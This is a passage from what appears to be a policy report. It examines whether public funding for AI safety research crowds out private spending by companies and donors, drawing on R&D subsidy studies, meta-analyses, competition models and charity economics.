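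Without the instrument, the elasticity falls from 0.518 to less than 0.17. Moretti and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. Governments may favour struggling industries, which would hide part of the benefit of public funding. Errors in the public spending figures would also weaken the apparent link. Finally, defence research may attract more private money than other public research does, in which case 0.518 would be too high for most non-defence programmes.

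The French companies responded less. Ten percent more subsidy led a company to spend about 1.2 percent more of its own money on research, or €0.85 for each public euro at average spending levels, though the margin of error includes zero. For French industries as a whole, the increase was about 3.5 percent, and Moretti and colleagues suggest that rivals also increased their research. But for defence subsidies alone, single companies responded more strongly than industries. The French data therefore don't show whether rivals add to the effect or reduce it.

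A company might also win subsidies by relabelling ordinary spending as research. Moretti and colleagues think this cannot fully explain their results, because productivity rose along with private research, and relabelling alone would not raise productivity. They also found that public research in one country tends to raise private research in the same industry abroad. A British safety programme might likewise change what companies in California spend, and that change would not appear in British data.

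### Turning a percentage into dollars

An elasticity of 0.5 does not mean that a public dollar brings in 50 cents, because 5 percent of a large private budget can be far more money than 10 percent of a small public one. As with Lach's Israeli estimate, the conversion into dollars depends on the ratio of private to public spending:

extra private dollars per extra public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

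The American aerospace industry spent $5.349 billion of its own money on research in 2002 and received $4.306 billion from the government, a ratio of 1.24. An elasticity of 0.518 therefore gives 0.518 × 1.24 = 0.64, or 64 cents of extra private research per public dollar.

Private research spending is larger relative to public spending across American industry than in aerospace. Moretti and colleagues estimate that moving $11.3 billion from tax credits to grants would produce $30.7 billion of research. Subtracting the grants leaves $19.4 billion of private money, or $1.72 per public dollar. Their elasticity is the same as for aerospace, but the implied ratio of private to public spending is about 3.3 instead of 1.24.

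In AI safety, the ratio of private to public funding depends heavily on what one counts. Philanthropies gave roughly $566 million in 2025. If public spending means only the two British grant funds, and we treat their whole $43 million as a single year's money, the ratio is about 13 and an elasticity of 0.5 implies $6.60 of private money per public dollar. Including the British and American government institutes brings public spending to about $142 million, which lowers the ratio to 4 and the implied private money to $2. Adding frontier companies' unpublished safety budgets to private funding would raise both figures again. The formula is undefined for a country with no public spending on AI safety, because it divides by zero.

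None of these figures is a forecast. The elasticity comes from companies that received defence contracts, and foundations have no reason to respond in the same proportion.

The formula is also accurate only for small changes. Moretti and colleagues use it to estimate that private aerospace research would fall by 36 percent (0.70 × 0.518) without defence money, which made up 70 percent of public research in the industry. The equation behind their elasticity gives a fall of about 47 percent for a cut that large. A new safety programme could easily double or triple public grants, so the formula would be inaccurate there too.

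### What happens when economists pool the studies

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of research on this question and called the findings "ambivalent". When they weighted about thirty studies equally, the results leaned towards crowding in. They declined to combine the estimates statistically because the studies covered different periods, technologies and mixtures of public support, and few resembled an experiment. They argued that an average could hide the cases in which public money clearly displaced private money, and thought it more useful to find out when that happens.

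*Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* (Ugur and Trushin, 2022) summarises several reviews that count studies by their findings. Of the 74 studies in García-Quevedo's 2004 review, 38 found that private spending rose, 19 found no significant effect and 17 found that it fell. A later review by Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues found a rise in 60 percent of cases. Overall, Ugur and Trushin say that 40 to 45 percent of estimates show no additional private spending or some crowding out.

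That figure sounds worse than it is, because economists who study subsidies usually use "additionality" to mean a rise in private spending (crowding in). If a company receives $1 million and its own spending stays the same, they record no additionality, even though *d* is 0 and the company does $1 million more research. In a later collection of 347 subsidy estimates, only 29 (8.4 percent) showed statistically significant crowding out. However, many of the studies were too small to detect a modest effect, so some estimates classed as "no effect" may have missed a little crowding out or crowding in.

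Counting results also doesn't correct for publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a clear result with the expected sign, and journals are more likely to accept it. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains that the missing studies differ systematically from the published ones, so a summary of the published ones is biased.

If grants had no effect on private spending, a study of 10,000 companies would find an effect close to zero. Results from studies of 50 companies each would vary widely by chance, with some showing large increases in spending and others large decreases. If only the studies showing large increases were published, the average published effect would be positive.

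This leaves a trace that economists can use. They plot each estimate against its precision, which should give a symmetrical funnel, wide among the imprecise studies and narrow among the precise ones. If one side of the funnel is thin, studies are probably missing. They then fit a line through the estimates:

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved an estimate. The slope, β₁, measures publication bias. The intercept, β₀, is the effect one would expect a study to find if its standard error were zero. *The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor* (2026) applies the same test in labour economics.

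For example, suppose the average effect is 0.22 in studies with a standard error of 0.10 and 0.12 in those with a standard error of 0.05. The line through these points has a slope of 2 and reaches 0.02 when the standard error is zero. A simple average would be 0.17, more than eight times as large.

The correction can go too far, because studies of programmes for small companies often have small samples, and small companies tend to respond more strongly to grants. An economist who doesn't control for company size would mistake this real difference for bias.

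Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, applied this approach to 52 studies published since 2000, allowing for differences in samples and methods. They rejected crowding out but found no evidence of substantial additionality in the economists' sense. On average, companies added the public money to their existing spending, and not much more. An earlier World Bank analysis of nearly 40 papers was more favourable. It found that government funding significantly increases R&D investment, according to ITIF (2013), an American technology policy institute.

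### The estimate of 7.5 cents

Dimos, Pugh and three other economists returned to the question in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (2022) and found that subsidies had a small positive effect after correction. They estimated that an extra public dollar leads companies to spend 7.5 cents more of their own, which would make *d* about −0.075.

They reached this figure with the same conversion as above. The corrected elasticity was about 0.015, and private research spending was about five times as large as public support. Multiplying 0.015 by 5 gives 0.075.

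This number rests on much less evidence than the finding that the effect is positive. The main analysis used 25 subsidy studies, but only six reported elasticities, and only four of those gave enough information to calculate the ratio of public to private money. The elasticity also depends on whether publication bias and the true effect are assumed to have stayed constant over the years. When Dimos and colleagues assumed they had, they got 0.003, the same as in the 2016 analysis and equivalent to about 1.5 cents per dollar. When they let both change, the estimate rose roughly fivefold. The second version fits the data better, but 32 subsidy estimates in total are too few to make the difference between 2 cents and 8 reliable.

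Publication bias seems to have changed over time. Dimos and colleagues suggest that crowding out was a surprising finding in early work such as Wallsten's, and that researchers later sought novelty in positive effects. They also found that subsidies were more effective in more recent data, even after correction, and suspect that agencies learned which projects to choose. If so, a new agency for AI safety grants might at first do worse than the recent averages.

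Studies tended to report larger effects if they ignored the selection problem, and smaller ones if they compared changes over time between subsidised and unsubsidised companies. Two of the four versions of the main analysis found weaker effects among high-technology companies, which is discouraging for AI, though the other two found no clear difference.

There seems to be no newer pooled estimate. *The impact of R&D policies*, a more recent review of about 20 years of studies, concludes that public support is highly effective in stimulating private research but that its effects on innovation and productivity are less certain. The review does not calculate a new average, so its more optimistic conclusion does not overturn the correction.

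### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | Elasticity | Private dollars per public dollar | Extra private money per extra public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aerospace, 2002 (Moretti and colleagues) | 0.518 | 1.24 | $0.64 |
| American industry as a whole (Moretti and colleagues) | 0.518 | about 3.3 | $1.72 |
| French companies (Moretti and colleagues) | 0.119 | about 7 | €0.85 |
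| Pooled company studies (Dimos and colleagues) | 0.015 | about 5 | $0.075 |

The elasticities themselves differ by a factor of about 35 between the first rows and the last, so the ratio of private to public spending cannot explain the gap.

The results conflict less when we compare companies with companies. The French estimate of 0.119 has a margin of error from about −0.02 to 0.25, which includes the pooled estimate of 0.015. In money, that range is from a loss of about 10 cents per euro to a gain of about €1.80. The French companies may therefore have responded much more strongly than the average company in the pooled studies, or no differently.

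The industry estimate is harder to reconcile with the pooled figure, because even the bottom of its range, 0.12, is eight times as large. It includes the responses of rivals, which company studies leave out or even subtract. It also measures the effect of changes in defence funding. A defence ministry often pays for laboratories and skills that a company can reuse in civilian projects, while a typical innovation grant is much smaller and tied to one project.

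Differences in method probably explain some of the rest. The defence instrument roughly tripled the estimated elasticity, from less than 0.17 to 0.518, but made it far less precise. The publication-bias correction discounts large, imprecise estimates, even when they come from a better method. This does not mean that the pooled figure is too low. Among the subsidy studies that Dimos and colleagues examined, those with an instrumental variable reported similar or smaller effects, so the large increase in the defence study is unusual. No study has applied both approaches to the same programme, which would be necessary to determine how much of the gap each cause explains.

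The estimates agree that public money does not, on average, reduce what companies spend on research. For a grant programme aimed at AI companies, the cautious assumption is that *d* is near zero across a broad mix of recipients and that the grants will attract no extra private money. On a $100 million programme, the pooled estimate would add $7.5 million in private spending, while the aerospace figure would add $64 million. A government that planned on the larger sum could get far less research than it expected.

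Even if *d* is zero for total research, companies could still have cut safety research, as with the start-up that spent its savings on a coding assistant. The OECD data would not show such a cut because they cover industries as broad as chemicals or telecommunications equipment.

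## Whether frontier companies would cut their own safety research

Public grants could affect a frontier company's safety research in two ways. If the company wins a grant, the evidence on large companies suggests that it would add little research and might cut some of its own. If a university wins the grant and publishes its findings, the company may free ride by using them instead of paying for similar work.

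Most public safety grants would work through published findings. AI Forge, for example, pays university teams, but DARPA and NSF drew up its 15 research challenges with representatives of frontier companies and government agencies. DARPA and NSF plan to revisit the challenges every six months.

Free riding by companies would not show up in a university's accounts, because the university loses no money. The formula *d*(1 − *r*) still works if *d* is what companies save on their own safety research, as a share of the grant, and *r* is the share of that saving they spend on other safety work. Suppose a $1 million grant pays for a test that detects deceptive models, and a company drops its own $400,000 project to build one. It spends $100,000 of the saving on other safety research and $300,000 on its next model. Then *d* is 0.4, *r* is 0.25 and crowding out across the field is 0.3.

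Unlike money, a published test is available to every company at once. If three companies each respond in this way, private safety spending falls by $900,000, almost as much as the grant. But the three projects would have produced much the same test, so the field loses far less knowledge than it would if the projects had been unrelated.

### What the free-riding argument assumes

The argument that public grants would lead a frontier company to cut its own safety research assumes that the company can use the public findings, that those findings replace work it would have paid for, and that it doesn't spend the savings on more safety research.

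Companies seem to use some outside safety research. FAR.AI, a non-profit laboratory, claims in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its work has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, though it doesn't say which practices or companies. But a company needs its own researchers to apply outside results. If a university team develops a method on a small public model, for example, someone who knows the company's much larger model may have to test whether it works there. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that companies that take part in scientific research are more likely to be the first to use public science. A company that closed its interpretability team would therefore find it harder to benefit from outside interpretability research.

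*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether public findings replace company research. It covers American listed companies between 1980 and 2015 and separates three things universities produce: scientific papers, patented inventions and people with PhDs. Its instrumental variable is the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set federal agencies' research budgets. A change in a subcommittee's membership can alter the funding of a science for reasons unrelated to its commercial promise.

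The table shows how companies responded to an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely values are spread.

| What universities produced more of | Company patents | Company scientific papers | Scientists employed (from a professional directory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents relevant to the company | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| PhD theses similar to the company's patents | +53% | +22% | +9% |
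| Scientific papers relevant to the company | little effect | little effect | little effect |

If safety research follows this pattern, a paper on deceptive models would displace very little company research. A finished monitoring tool is closer to a patented invention and could displace more. However, Arora and colleagues suspect that university patents reduce company research partly because start-ups use them to compete with established companies. A start-up that sells monitoring tools to OpenAI is a supplier rather than a rival, so that part of the effect may not occur in AI safety.

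Companies at the forefront of their technology also responded less to university inventions and gained more from PhDs. These results are a reason to doubt that public grants would lead frontier AI companies to cut much of their own safety research. But the data end in 2015, and Arora and colleagues mention AI as an exception to large companies' general retreat from basic research, so the results don't provide an estimate of how much AI companies would cut.

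Public research can also increase private spending, because a new method can make further work more valuable. A company can do little about a model's hidden reasoning if it has no way to inspect it. Once a university publishes a way to inspect it, the company has a reason to use the method on every new model, investigate the results and try to fix any problems.

DARPA and NSF say many of the AI problems most important to national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial uses. If so, companies have little work on these problems that public grants could replace.

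The argument's last assumption is that the company spends its savings on something other than safety. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing gives this some support. In it, Anthropic says that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company that no longer needs 20 engineers for a safety project can easily find other work for them.

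Those engineers may not want other work, though. Many safety researchers chose the field because they worry about AI, and a company that moved them to product development could lose them to a competitor. A company that gives safety a fixed share of its computing power would also have to use any computing power it saved for other safety work, which makes *r* equal to 1. This holds only while the company keeps to the fixed share.

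### Why companies pay for safety research

How far a company would cut back also depends on why it does the research. Some safety research makes products more reliable. Customers will not pay for an AI agent that deletes their files, so companies would work on this problem without any public support. If public grants produced a free solution, it could replace some of that work. But competitors would get the same solution, so a company that wants a more reliable agent than theirs would still have to do more research of its own.

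Other research meets a legal duty or protects a company's reputation. Suppose a company has to show that its model won't help people make biological weapons, and plans to spend $5 million developing a test. If a public laboratory releases a test that regulators accept, the company can use it and save most of the $5 million. Public funding is most likely to displace this type of research because the company gains little from exceeding the standard. The exception is when a better test leads regulators to raise the standard, since they can hardly require a test that doesn't exist.

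Finally, some research mainly benefits people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are spread among many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 company publications and found that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it.

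*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others, and that public grants remain essential. Such grants displace little private research because companies do little of it. Companies could easily cut the research they do, since it depends on the convictions of their leaders and staff, and customers would hardly notice.

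### What models of competition predict

Economists have built several models of how AI companies decide what to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one supplier of an AI model and several companies that build products with it, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The supplier and the companies can all pay for training data that makes the model safer. Each company buys data until one more unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Its own investment is

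*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

where *k*ₘ is the amount of safety data the company wants and *n*^ρ is the useful amount the supplier provides. A company that wants 100 units buys 70 if the supplier provides 30, and 40 if the supplier provides 60. Tsoy points out that the total never falls. But it doesn't rise either until the supplier provides more than 100 units, by which time the company has stopped investing altogether. If publicly funded research took the supplier's place, this would be full crowding out.

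Public research might instead make the company's own safety work cheaper. In Tsoy's model, the amount of safety data a company wants is

*k*ₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the cost of a unit of data, β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents, and b and A together measure how much accidents reduce profits. Suppose β is 1, so that doubling the data halves the accidents. If a new public method halves λ, the company wants 41 percent more safety data but, leaving the supplier aside, spends 29 percent less on it. Judged by its spending, this would look like crowding out, even though the company was doing more safety work than before.

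Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice to customers, not catastrophes, so it best fits work on product reliability. It also leaves out the race to build the most capable AI system.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled the race between AI companies. In their model, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster that hurts every company. They found that cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if the difficulty of keeping a system safe rises fast enough with its performance.

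They didn't examine cheaper safety knowledge, but their equations include a term for how much safety a given amount of computing power produces. Publishing a better safety method would increase that term for every company. For two identical companies that each might cause a disaster, the equations imply that each spends an amount on safety proportional to

*x*²(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the probability that a company does not cause a disaster. The *x*² is the probability that neither company causes one, so that there is still a prize to win. The 1 − *x* is the risk that the company could still remove by spending more.

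With the returns to computing power that Jensen and colleagues use in their illustration, better safety methods increase *x*. The expression is 0.063 when *x* is 0.3, rises to 0.148 when *x* is two-thirds, and falls to 0.081 when *x* is 0.9. Free safety findings would therefore lead companies in a very dangerous race to spend more on safety, because the findings make the prize more likely to survive. Once companies were fairly safe, further findings would lead them to spend less.

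Companies may also respond by building riskier systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which researchers share a safety breakthrough with every company. Each company could use it to build the same system more safely, but might instead build a more powerful one to beat its rivals. This competition can cancel the breakthrough's whole benefit, unless companies are already building the most powerful systems they practically can and so cannot trade the extra safety for performance.

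*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how fast to develop AI but whose safety effort is fixed, so it cannot predict whether they would cut their safety budgets. It does illustrate how little extra safety research may achieve during a race. In the main scenario, three companies each spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Requiring all three to raise that share to 25 percent would lower the risk to about 54 percent, while a common limit on capability research would lower it to about 4 percent. These numbers depend on a hypothetical scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts.

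The models rest on different assumptions about what public research does, so their predictions differ on whether companies would spend less. In Tsoy's model, the supplier provides finished safety work that a company would otherwise buy, whereas in the model by Jensen and colleagues, better methods make a company's own work more productive. A ready-made test is closer to the first case, and a new way to study AI systems is closer to the second. None of the models uses data on what companies spend on safety.

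### What companies have given to outside researchers

Companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to observe than their own safety budgets. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into a fund of over $10 million run by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also lists four philanthropic donors but does not specify how much the companies gave.

In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The projects included software to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and tests of whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund that paid for these projects is winding down. The Forum has said only that it will spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects.

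Public funding might have contributed to the lack of new grants. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also give to Britain's Alignment Project, which started in 2025, so they may have moved their donations there from the Forum's fund. In that case the field would have lost nothing. But the lack of grants could also be because the Meridian Institute, which originally ran the Forum's fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In any case, the fund is too small to show what the companies would do with their own safety teams.

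Nvidia's gift of computing time to British research in October 2026 is much larger. Nvidia values it at $50 million a year, while the British government plans to spend roughly $80 million a year running the AI Security Institute. Most of the time will go to the wider group of British AI safety and security researchers, and the rest to three university groups. One of these, a laboratory led by University College London, is exploring new open-source AI architectures, which is not in itself safety research.

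Nvidia's gift came in the same month as the British government's extra £120 million for the institute, so it may be an example of crowding in, but the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could have prompted both. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in British AI research, since it sells the chips that researchers use and will deliver the computing time through its British cloud partners. Because Nvidia is a chip maker rather than a frontier company, its gift is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond to public research.

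### Promises and undisclosed budgets

Frontier companies have sometimes promised to reserve resources for safety. Keeping such a promise would prevent them from moving any savings elsewhere. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

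Companies have also weakened promises about how they develop AI. In a review covered by Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These commitments did not concern research budgets, and nothing suggests that public grants caused the changes. But the changes suggest that a government shouldn't rely on a voluntary promise to keep *r* high.

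Anthropic has published more about its safety spending than most companies, but it has not published a budget. Its draft prospectus did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic said that safety received 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in one week in July 2026, and 12 percent of the computing power for the part of that work driven by AI systems.

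Anthropic's computing bill gives a rough upper limit on its computing costs for safety research. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and all of that money paid for research and development, safety's share would be about $540 million. The true amount is probably much lower, because the $8.95 billion also covers running Claude for customers. Salaries would add to the safety total. Even a quarter of the $540 million would be large compared with the roughly $566 million that philanthropies gave in all of 2025, so a modest percentage cut at one company could outweigh a small public programme.

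Other sources do not show how much companies spend on safety research either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share of companies' publications by having a language model sort them by title. That share can differ from the share of spending, because a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project, and a company that stops publishing its safety research appears to have stopped doing it.

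Budgets for a single year would not be enough to measure crowding out either. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If safety's share of that spending fell from 10 percent to 6 percent over the same period, the amount spent on safety would still more than double. Neither the smaller share nor the larger amount would show what Anthropic would have spent on safety without public research.

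Without disclosed budgets, nobody can measure whether frontier companies cut or expand their safety research when governments fund more of it. Economists would need several years of safety spending from each company, broken down by subject using consistent definitions. They could then check, for example, whether companies spent less on studying deceptive models after a large public programme on that subject, while their spending on other safety problems held steady.

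## Why a donor may give less when the government gives more

A donor to AI safety research usually just wants the research to exist, no matter who pays for it. Economists call such research a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they contributed. A donor who cares only about total funding therefore has a reason to give less when the government gives more.

Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, concluded that donors would cut their gifts by exactly a dollar for every dollar that the government took from them in tax and spent on the same cause. Roberts (1984), in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers*, reached the same result independently. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, gave a more general version and showed when it stops being true. Economists call the result the neutrality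 theorem because the government's spending leaves total funding for the cause unchanged.

### One donor and one cause

Suppose a donor has wealth *W* and divides it between personal consumption and a gift *g* to a cause on which the government spends *G*. The donor wants to make this as large as possible:

(1 − *a*) log(*W* − *g*) + *a* log(*g* + *G*)

Here *a* is the weight the donor puts on the cause, and the logarithms mean that each further dollar matters less than the one before. The donor does best when the last dollar is worth the same in both uses:

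(1 − *a*)/(*W* − *g*) = *a*/(*g* + *G*)

Solving for the gift gives

*g* = *aW* − (1 − *a*)*G*

as long as the answer is positive. If it is negative, the gift is zero, because a donor cannot take money out of the cause.

A donor with $1,000 million and a weight of 0.05 on the cause gives $50 million when there is no public spending. If the government spends $20 million raised from other people, the donor's gift falls to 50 − 0.95 × 20 = $31 million. The cause then receives $51 million, only $1 million more than before.

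To this donor, the public money is like a $20 million windfall that has already gone to the cause. The donor would have spent only 5 percent of such a windfall, or $1 million, on the cause, and so gives $19 million less.

If the donor pays the $20 million in tax, there is no windfall. The donor has $980 million left and gives 0.05 × 980 − 0.95 × 20 = $30 million. The total is still $50 million, and the donor has the same $950 million to consume.

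| Public spending | Who pays the tax | Donor's gift | Total for the cause | Private money lost per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $50m | $50m | – |
| $20m | Other people | $31m | $51m | $0.95 |
| $20m | The donor | $30m | $50m | $1.00 |
| $100m | Either | 0 | $100m | $0.50 |

In the last row, the government has spent so much that the donor stops giving. From then on, every further public dollar adds a full dollar to the total.

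The theorem also holds when there are many donors, and Roberts's proof doesn't assume a particular formula for their preferences. Suppose the government taxes Anna and Ben $10 each and gives the $20 to a laboratory they both support. If Ben cuts his gift by $10, Anna can cut hers by $10 too, which leaves her with the same consumption and the laboratory with the same budget. The tax has not given her any new options, so her old choice is still her best one. The same is true of Ben. They don't need to be equally rich or pay equal taxes, as long as each was giving at least as much as they were taxed.

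With more donors of this kind, crowding out is almost complete even when other people pay the tax. Ten donors with $1,000 million each and a weight of 0.05 would give about $52 million in total. This is barely more than one of them would give alone, because each relies on the other nine. A $20 million grant would cut their total gifts by $19.9 million.

### What has to be true

The theorem depends on four conditions:

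- Donors care about their own consumption and the total spent on the cause, but not about who provides the money.
- Public money buys the same thing as their gifts.
- The tax falls on people who already give, and takes no more from any of them than they were giving.
- Donors know about the public spending, and each chooses a gift while treating the other donors' gifts as given.

The third condition fails for AI safety, since most taxpayers give nothing to it. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, stress that neutrality holds only when the government moves money among people who contribute. But this failure alone may not matter much. In the worked example, crowding out fell only from 100 to 95 percent when other people paid the tax.

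The limit on the size of the tax matters more. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods*, point out that voluntary gifts in a large economy fall far short of what people would collectively want. To fill the gap, a government would have to tax people more than they had been giving, and its spending would then increase the total. British and American grants for AI safety are still much too small to displace all private giving to the field, but a grant can easily exceed one laboratory's private income. If foundations would have given a laboratory $1 million and it wins a public grant of $5 million, it can lose at most $1 million, so *d* cannot exceed 0.2.

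Roberts found that donors cut back on a large scale during the Great Depression. The table shows spending on relief for the poor in 120 American urban areas, in 1929 dollars.

| Year | Public relief | Private relief |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | $33m | $10m |
| 1932 | $315m | $72m |
| 1933 | $558m | $37m |
| 1935 | $1,035m | $15m |

Public and private relief both grew until 1932, as need increased. Private relief then fell by about four-fifths while public relief more than tripled. Donors' loss of income could also explain the fall, but Roberts notes that private relief did not fall in the depression of the 1890s. During that depression, public relief in New York City grew by only 15 percent, and one of the city's main charities, the Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor, quadrupled its spending.

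Although private giving fell, the poor received far more in total. Between 1932 and 1935, private relief fell by only 8 cents for each extra dollar of public relief, because there was so little private relief to begin with. The figures don't fit the theorem exactly, though. If donors had cared only about the total, they would have stopped giving before public spending raised it, but they still gave $37 million in 1933.

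The New York charity turned to other work. Its donations fell by 70 percent between 1932 and 1938, and it handed many families over to public relief departments. A social work journal reported in 1939 that the charity saw the change as a chance to expand its health work. Any money it moved to health work stayed in the field if the field means help for the poor in general, but not if it means only relief payments.

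The theorem also does not always apply to subsidies for private gifts. Suppose the government refunds half of every gift and raises everyone's taxes to pay for the refunds. A donor who pays 1 percent of all taxes can then add $100 to the cause for $50.50. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that raising this kind of subsidy increases total funding for the cause if people want more of both the cause and their own consumption as they get richer. But if the government takes the refunds out of money it was going to spend on the cause, a $100 gift costs the donor $50 and adds only $50, so small subsidies have no effect on the total.

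### Why people give at all

If donors care only about the total, strange predictions follow. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that in this model, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because almost everyone relies on someone else. Millions of people give to charity, so Andreoni concluded that the model had "little, if any, predictive power". Bernheim (1986) extended the theorem to taxes on wages. If everyone gave to the same cause, they would work as much as before and cut their gifts by the amount of the tax. Bernheim considered such implications untenable and called for a new look at why people give.

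Andreoni (1990) argued in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* that people also enjoy giving itself, a feeling he called a warm glow. In his account, people who feel it do not regard a government's dollar as equal to their own, so crowding out is incomplete.

Suppose the donor in the worked example splits the weight of 0.05 equally between the total and the size of the donor's own gift. Without public spending, the gift is still $50 million. When other people pay for $20 million of public spending, the gift falls to about $42 million instead of $31 million, which reduces crowding out from 95 to 38 percent. A donor who cared only about the size of the gift would not cut it at all.

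A donor who cares only about the total may also think public money is spent less usefully than its own. If a foundation believes government reviewers choose safety projects half as valuable as the ones it funds, it will treat $20 million of public grants as $10 million. The gift in the example then falls to $40.5 million, and crowding out is 47.5 percent.

Public money can also make a gift more attractive. Gayle (2024), in *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, explains that some donors see a grant as a substitute for their own gift, while others give more because the grant signals quality or pays for something that makes their gift more useful. For example, if a government buys a laboratory's computers, a foundation has more reason to pay the researchers who will use them. Gayle's estimates suggest that donors differ in this way, so the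 average response can be zero even when some donors give much more and others much less.

### What a fixed budget changes

A foundation chooses among projects and causes, whereas the donor in the example chooses between safety research and their own consumption. If a foundation sets its AI safety budget before choosing recipients, a public grant can change which laboratories the foundation supports, but not how much it spends on the field.

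Suppose a foundation has set aside $50 million for AI safety and wants one laboratory to receive 10 percent of all the money that it and the government spend on the field. Without public money, it gives the laboratory $5 million. If the government then grants the laboratory $4 million, total spending rises to $54 million and the laboratory's 10 percent rises to $5.4 million. The foundation now gives the laboratory only $1.4 million and spends the $3.6 million it saved on other safety projects. Recipient-level crowding out, *d*, is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9. The retained share, *r*, is 1, so field-level crowding out is 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0.

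Now suppose the foundation has fixed only its overall budget of $1,000 million for all causes, and wants AI safety to receive 5 percent of the combined total of that budget and the government's $4 million grant. That share is $50.2 million, of which the grant covers $4 million. The foundation therefore cuts its own safety spending from $50 million to $46.2 million and moves $3.8 million to causes such as malaria nets.

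| | No public grant | AI safety budget fixed | Only overall budget fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grant to the laboratory | 0 | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Foundation's gift to the laboratory | $5.0m | $1.4m | $1.0m |
| Foundation's gifts to other safety projects | $45.0m | $48.6m | $45.2m |
| Total for AI safety | $50.0m | $54.0m | $50.2m |
| *d* | – | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| *r* | – | 1 | 0.05 |
| Field-level crowding out | – | 0 | 0.95 |

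The laboratory loses nearly the same amount of private money in both cases, but the field gains $4 million in the first and only $200,000 in the second.

A fixed budget keeps money in the field only until the foundation next reviews the budget. If a government starts spending $100 million a year on AI safety, a foundation may keep this year's budget and set a lower one next year. A study that covered only the first year would miss the later cut and find no crowding out at the field level.

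There is little evidence on how often donors switch causes in response to public spending. *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (De Wit, 2017) compared 19 countries and found that government spending on health and social protection led donors to shift towards the environment, international aid and the arts. A later version, *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2018), found no link between government spending and the amounts people gave to each field. Public spending may therefore affect which causes people support without much changing how much money each cause receives from them. Countries differ in many other ways that affect giving, and most of these donors were households, which rarely set budgets as foundations do.

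### Why experiments and field data disagree

Laboratory experiments can come close to the theorem's conditions. Participants receive money that they can keep or put into a shared fund that benefits the group. In some groups, the experimenter takes a compulsory contribution and puts it into the fund. If people cared only about their own money and the fund's total, those groups would cut their voluntary contributions by the same amount.

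In Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, crowding out was incomplete, and participants who paid the tax were significantly more cooperative than the theory predicted. Andreoni took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing. Some participants may also have failed to work out their best choice, which would look the same in the data.

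De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, pooled experiments and field studies. An extra dollar of government support was associated with an average fall of 64 cents in private donations in experiments, and an average rise of 6 cents in other data. About two-thirds of all estimates were negative and one-third positive.

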